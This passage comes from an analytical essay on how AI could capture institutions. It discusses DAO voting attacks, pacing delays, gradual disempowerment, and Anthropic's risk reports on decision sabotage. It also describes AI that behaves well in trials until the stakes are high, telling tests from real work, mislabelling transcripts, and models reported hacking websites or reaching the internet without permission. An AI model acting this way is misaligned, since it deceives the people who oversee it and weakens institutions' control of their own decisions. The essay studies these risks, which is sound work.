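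Six days after the first attack, someone using a different account tried again with more tokens, and the members did not have enough votes to stop it. But a day earlier the members had proposed locking the funds away forever, and their proposal would take effect first. The attacker agreed to withdraw in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the project's escape partly to luck, because the original attacker had bought too few tokens.

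At another project, Synthetify, a longer delay did not help. Over two months, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, each open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. Knowing that nobody was watching, the attacker then hid the theft in another proposal and passed it unopposed. Such neglect is common. In the projects that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, on average only about 5% of all tokens were used in a vote.

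*Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes giving tokens more voting weight the longer their owner has held them, a defence that does not depend on anyone watching. Tokens borrowed for a few seconds would then carry almost no weight. The defence would work less well against an AI that bought tokens early and waited.

Stock exchanges use automatic delays too. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% in a day, American exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes. They do the same at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices collapsed within minutes, a five-second pause in one important market was enough for prices there to stop falling and begin to recover. Because a simple number triggers the halt, nobody has to understand why prices are falling before trading stops.

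An institution could set similar triggers. A planning office might pause automatically if its approval rate for one developer doubled within a month, or if a single AI supplier handled more than half its files. A patient AI could stay below these limits, but it would then gain influence more slowly. False alarms would also do more harm than on a stock exchange, where investors can easily wait 15 minutes. If the office stopped issuing permits for weeks, families waiting for homes would suffer.

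Constitutions can impose much longer delays. Sweden's parliament normally has to approve a constitutional change twice, with a general election in between, so voters can remove the politicians who proposed it. Hungary's parliament could change the constitution with only its two-thirds majority.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause but argues that developers need to slow down enough to manage the risks. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days far too short.

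A waiting period might delay AI progress by a few months. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The delays would be short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates use forecasting models from the same group, the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation.

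Amodei's wait would slow AI research more than it would slow capture, since the wait alone would not stop a ministry from using a new model on the day of its release. A separate wait before officials could rely on a new model for important decisions would address capture more directly. Either wait would be as useless as Synthetify's seven days if nobody examined the model in the meantime. Amodei also wants mandatory outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, which would at least make someone responsible for examining the model.

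## Would institutions hand over influence without being attacked?

People could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did what its users asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen without any AI planning it, so tests that look for misbehaving models could miss it. The paper's argument is broader than capture because it covers whole societies, but much of it concerns why ministries, courts and armies serve people.

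### Why states need their citizens

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or complain. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have influence because institutions need them. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools. One that relies on taxes has to keep its people productive and mostly willing to pay, and one that needs soldiers cannot treat their families too badly. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

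Oil states show what can happen when a government needs its people less. A government funded by oil instead of taxes has less reason to consult citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

AI could have a similar effect on any state. If AI did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI profits. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would need fewer officers who might disobey, and it could stop protests before they grew. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI to tell them what the law required.

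The comparison with oil has limits. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong. Pensioners in most democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. Governments may therefore keep serving people they don't need, as long as those people can remove them. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

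### Competition and feedback

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competitors would overtake any company or country that saw the danger and kept humans in charge. Firms that check every AI decision would lose business to firms that don't. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules, while using AI brings few equivalent costs. Once people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, which makes AI harder to avoid. Governments would feel similar pressure from rival states, and rulers might like AI officials that never take bribes or form factions.

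The pressure to automate varies between institutions. A town's planning office has no rival that could put it out of business. Tight budgets and impatient applicants would push it to automate, but less strongly than a price war would, and the council could choose to accept slower decisions. An army that expects its enemy to automate has much less choice.

When people lose influence in one part of society, they can also lose it elsewhere. Suppose companies replace most of their staff with AI, and the state taxes the companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes. The companies can use their profits to lobby against rules that protect human jobs, and to change public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

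Culture could also change. In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such a belief going after it had harmed the humans who adopted it.

In the milder outcome they describe, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what governments do. In the worse one, AI outbids people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

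### Why no alarm would sound

Suppose a planning office buys an AI system to summarise applications. Two years later the system also drafts decisions, and planners usually sign them. After another five years, the planners who could assess a drainage report on their own have retired, and the office has not replaced them because it approves permits faster than ever.

Checks such as audits and police investigations are meant to catch people breaking rules, so they would miss a handover of influence in which nobody broke one. An auditor would find valid contracts and lower costs. The police would find no bribe, and a security team would find no unauthorised access, because the office had granted every permission itself. Staff would have nobody to report. Even a tribunal hearing an appeal might see nothing unusual if it used similar software.

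At this point the office may still serve the town well. If its decisions later drifted towards some other purpose, the office would be captured, and it might have nobody left who could notice the change.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring the loss of human influence directly. They would track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. The planning office could keep a similar record of how often planners changed the system's drafts. If they made changes less often, the drafts might have improved, or the planners might have stopped reading them.

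### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the handover, the institutions they would use to stop it would be under the same pressure. A parliament could protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from AI would lobby against this, and their growing wealth would make their lobbying more effective. Resistance would therefore be difficult, but it could still succeed, since parliaments have restricted rich industries before, including tobacco.

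Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture may not keep one another in check, because the influence between them can harm people as well as help them. A state can regulate a company in the public interest, but the company can also persuade the state to harm the public. Using one of these systems to repair another can also create a new weakness, as when people come to depend on the state for income.

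Kulveit and colleagues agree with optimists that earlier machines made people richer. But they note that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex work, and AI might do that work too.

A harder objection is that well-designed AI systems would warn their users. If everyone had a helpful assistant with a good understanding of politics, they might defend their interests better than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people wanted. An assistant might truthfully tell a company that replacing its staff would slightly weaken democracy, and that keeping them would bankrupt it. The company would probably still replace them. Good advice helps here only if people can also make binding agreements with their competitors.

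*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who gives a similar account, assume AI progress will continue without interruption. The argument depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at almost everything, though not on a sudden jump in ability. If progress stopped before then, states would still need workers. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes an early stop look less likely. It is weaker evidence about whether ministries will replace their staff, which also depends on law, budgets and habit.

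### Trust earned in minor work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to be careful about handing over influence. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important tasks long before anyone gave it important ones. A system that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail early, when its mistakes did little harm.

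They support this with evidence on how slowly organisations adopt AI where errors are costly. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because each stage had to be safe enough to justify the next.

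Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a hospital tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complex models spread slowly in medicine, but it also shows that a system can pass its early tests and reach patients before anyone discovers that it doesn't work.

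### A system that waits

A misaligned AI might behave well on every minor task because it expects to gain more influence later, much as the xz attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to address before and after release.

Suppose an office is choosing among 100 systems. Ninety are sound, nine make obvious mistakes, and one will misbehave only when its decisions matter. A good trial is very useful because it rejects all nine faulty systems. But it passes the last one, because decisions made in a trial don't matter, and a trial ten times longer would pass it too. That system's share of the remaining candidates rises slightly, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 91.

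Statistical evidence of reliability has a similar problem. If a system completes 300 tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, but only on tasks like those 300. The system may behave differently when a billion-pound contract is at stake, so a perfect record on parking permits isn't evidence that it would handle the contract reliably.

An office could instead make some tests look like important decisions. Suppose it plants 20 realistic fake cases among the real ones, and a waiting system recognises each fake 90% of the time. The chance that it misses at least one, and so gives itself away, is:

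1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

If the system recognises 99% of the fakes, the chance falls to 18%. The method therefore depends on how well AI can tell a test from real work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Waiting is also risky for the AI, because a routine upgrade might replace it before it gained any power. Mythos 5's recklessness in the British hacking test suggests that current models are more likely to misbehave openly than to wait for years, but a model that was waiting would not have caused such an incident.

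Offices also cannot always tell which tasks are minor. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. An AI that sorts complaints into "serious" and "routine" largely decides which ones an inspector reads, even though labelling documents sounds like a job for a beginner.

### How Anthropic rates the risk in governments

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes "decision sabotage", in which one of the company's models could use its influence over what decision-makers read to steer government actions towards the model's own interests. Anthropic thinks most of the risk outside AI developers' own use of its models comes from governments' use of them.

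The report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic thought that sabotage of this kind would require many small choices about what to show officials and their advisers, none of them obvious enough to raise concern. It named three factors that reduce the risk and rated each one.

| What reduces the risk | Anthropic's rating | Its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent bad aims | Strong | Tests found no goals that would lead it to mislead officials across many situations |
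| Governments adopt new technology cautiously | Moderate | Officials probably don't rely on the model enough for it to shape their views |
| Somebody would notice | Weak | Anthropic sees much less of what happens in governments than in its own offices |

Anthropic considered the first of these largely sufficient by itself. But part of its evidence that the model would behave the same way in government came from what it called "a few very lightweight assessments". It also said it could not fully rule out that an adversary had planted hidden behaviour in a model, partly because it could not test the model in realistic government conditions.

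The three ratings are less independent than they look. A model that hid its aims until officials trusted it could pass the alignment tests and would act only after governments had stopped being cautious. The assessment would then depend on monitoring, which Anthropic rated weakest.

Anthropic partly acknowledged this by listing events that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One was credible evidence that a major government using Claude had come to rely on a language model, whether Claude or a competitor's, in a way that let the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions.

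Anthropic had also made a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work and trained it to refuse fewer requests. Tests showed little or no change in deception or sabotage, but the model cooperated more often with apparent misuse, sometimes in ways the company had not intended. This is more relevant to the risk of officials abusing AI than to the risk of AI misleading officials, but a model that refuses less is also a weaker check on its users.

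### What changed by August

Anthropic's risk assessments have not always included the government pathway. It was listed ninth of nine in the *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and eighth of eight in February. The April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview covered six pathways, none of them about governments. In August the pathway was listed eighth again, as "undermining decisions within major governments".

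*making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the method Anthropic used in August. For each kind of misalignment, the company multiplied three quantities:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm nobody prevents

Anthropic has the least control over the last quantity when somebody else uses the model. It concluded that catastrophic harm was less likely from outside use than from use inside the company, and that harm from outside use was "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to the LessWrong post, its main reasons were that outsiders use the models less, and more cautiously, so the assessment still depended on slow adoption.

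Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the reason was a series of recent cybersecurity incidents, so the change was not a response to events in a government.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts much of the assessment for current models but criticises the distinction between misalignment that appears everywhere and misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic considers the second kind less likely to accompany serious harm. Mowshowitz points out that the model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice. Its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites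 in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

The August assessment received limited outside scrutiny. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

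### How much do governments rely on AI?

Government announcements are a poor guide to how much influence institutions hand over to AI, because a government can give software a title without letting it make decisions. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write and amend laws. That September, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and said it would make tenders free of corruption. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for the virtual minister.

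Other cases involve real work under close supervision. In 2025 the Scottish government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 public responses about regulating cosmetic procedures. Officials compared its results with their own and found them very similar. This is the kind of trial that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, and had already used AI on an aviation rule that was not yet public. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's top lawyer said it didn't need perfect rules, only ones that were "good enough". Officials would still review the drafts, but a reviewer with half an hour for a long rule would depend heavily on the AI that wrote it.

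The clearest case of hasty reliance came in 2025, when an engineer working for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to decide which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica found that the program processed only the first 10,000 or so characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The program marked over 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation. The department cancelled some of them and said that staff had reviewed the choices.

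AI also influences what officials read. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. The office is not a government, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim. But governments may act on such reports, and readers usually cannot tell what the AI left out.

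Spending is a poor measure of how much influence an institution has handed to an AI. The US State Department awarded Anthropic only $18,960 in 2026, according to the website Legis1, but an AI used through a cheap subscription can shape hundreds of memos.

These examples support the slow-adoption premise for formal decisions, which people still sign and usually review. They support it much less for drafting and summarising, the work that would let a model sabotage decisions. None of them shows a model heavily influencing a high-stakes decision by a major government. But the contract program shows that a determined team can skip the cautious stages, even with a system that has performed badly.

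### When a government distrusted its supplier

The Pentagon has treated dependence on an AI supplier as a danger. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Legis1 reported that Anthropic argued the label could restrict only Defense Department contracts, not its other business.

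On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

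This is evidence that governments do not hand over influence without thinking. Officials saw that somebody outside the government could change how an important system behaved, and they acted even though the system was useful to them. But they objected to the company's power over the model, not to the model's own aims. A government with the same worry could replace Claude with another company's model and remain just as dependent on AI.

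The dispute also bears on Kulveit and colleagues' point about soldiers who can refuse orders. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) notes that Anthropic's proposed terms would have kept a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. Anthropic, a private supplier, was trying to preserve a human check, and the government was resisting the company's conditions. An outsider could have seen either side as defending an institution's independence.

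### Getting rich within the law

AI systems might also gain power openly. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks AIs may gain wealth and status lawfully, through trade and compromise, because violence brings losses and its outcome is uncertain. He has argued for letting AIs own property and make contracts, which would give them something to lose if the legal system collapsed.

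AIs could come to own most of the world's wealth without anybody breaking a law. Suppose they own 1% of all wealth, their holdings grow by 20% a year, and everyone else's grow by 3%. The ratio of AI wealth to everyone else's would rise by a factor of 1.2/1.03, or about 1.165, each year, so AIs would own half of all wealth after about 30 years. People would by then be more than twice as rich as at the start, so many might see no reason to object. Taxes, competition between AIs or falling returns could slow this.

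Wealth of this kind is not capture as long as courts, ministries and elections keep doing their jobs. A parliament that gives AIs property rights after an open debate, and can still take those rights away, has not been captured either.

Influence gained legally can still be capture, however, because the industries Stigler described also captured their regulators largely within the law. If AI owners used their wealth to make a competition authority ignore their monopolies, the authority would be captured even if every donation was legal. Compromise makes such cases hard to judge. A parliament might give AIs more rights each year because refusing would cost jobs and tax revenue, and each agreement could be reasonable given the one before. To judge whether this was capture, we would need to know whether the parliament could still refuse, and whether its members had learned what they knew about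 the issue from the AIs that stood to gain.

Under Barnett's proposal, owning property would give an AI a reason to obey the law, but it would also let the AI pay for lobbying to change the law. Societies accept this trade-off for human companies partly because their owners are people who can go to prison.

### What people could stop, and what they will

*Takeover Not Required* argues that humans will hand control to AI willingly. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. The essay argues that optimists confuse what people could do with what they are likely to do. People could keep AI out of power grids and banks, or switch it off if it behaved strangely, but according to the essay they are unlikely to do either in time.

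One of its examples compares two investment firms that use equally good AI. At one firm, a team tries to understand every trade before approving it. The other trades immediately and makes far more money, because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The example assumes the AI is reliably better than human traders. If it were not, the careful firm might survive instead.

In 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. An AI shutdown during a crisis would last longer and do more harm, and experts would probably disagree about whether the danger was real.

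According to the essay, nobody knows what would happen if a president ordered every AI lab to shut down, either. The June 2026 order against Anthropic provides a partial answer, since the company complied the same day. That was easier than the shutdown MIRI has in mind, because customers could switch to other models. But the order does show that officials will sometimes act on disputed evidence, which the essay describes as unlikely.

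The essay's best argument is that once people have a benefit, they see losing it as a harm rather than a return to normal. If AI lets a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing the AI looks like letting 100 people die each week. The planning office would face a milder version of this, because after seven years of fast permits, going back to the old speed would look like a failure.

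An institution can make it less disruptive to stop using the AI by regularly working without it for a few days, as hospitals practise for power cuts, and by keeping enough trained staff to do so. Most offices could easily do this, but it costs money every year and slows work during each exercise, so a manager looking for savings would be tempted to cancel it.
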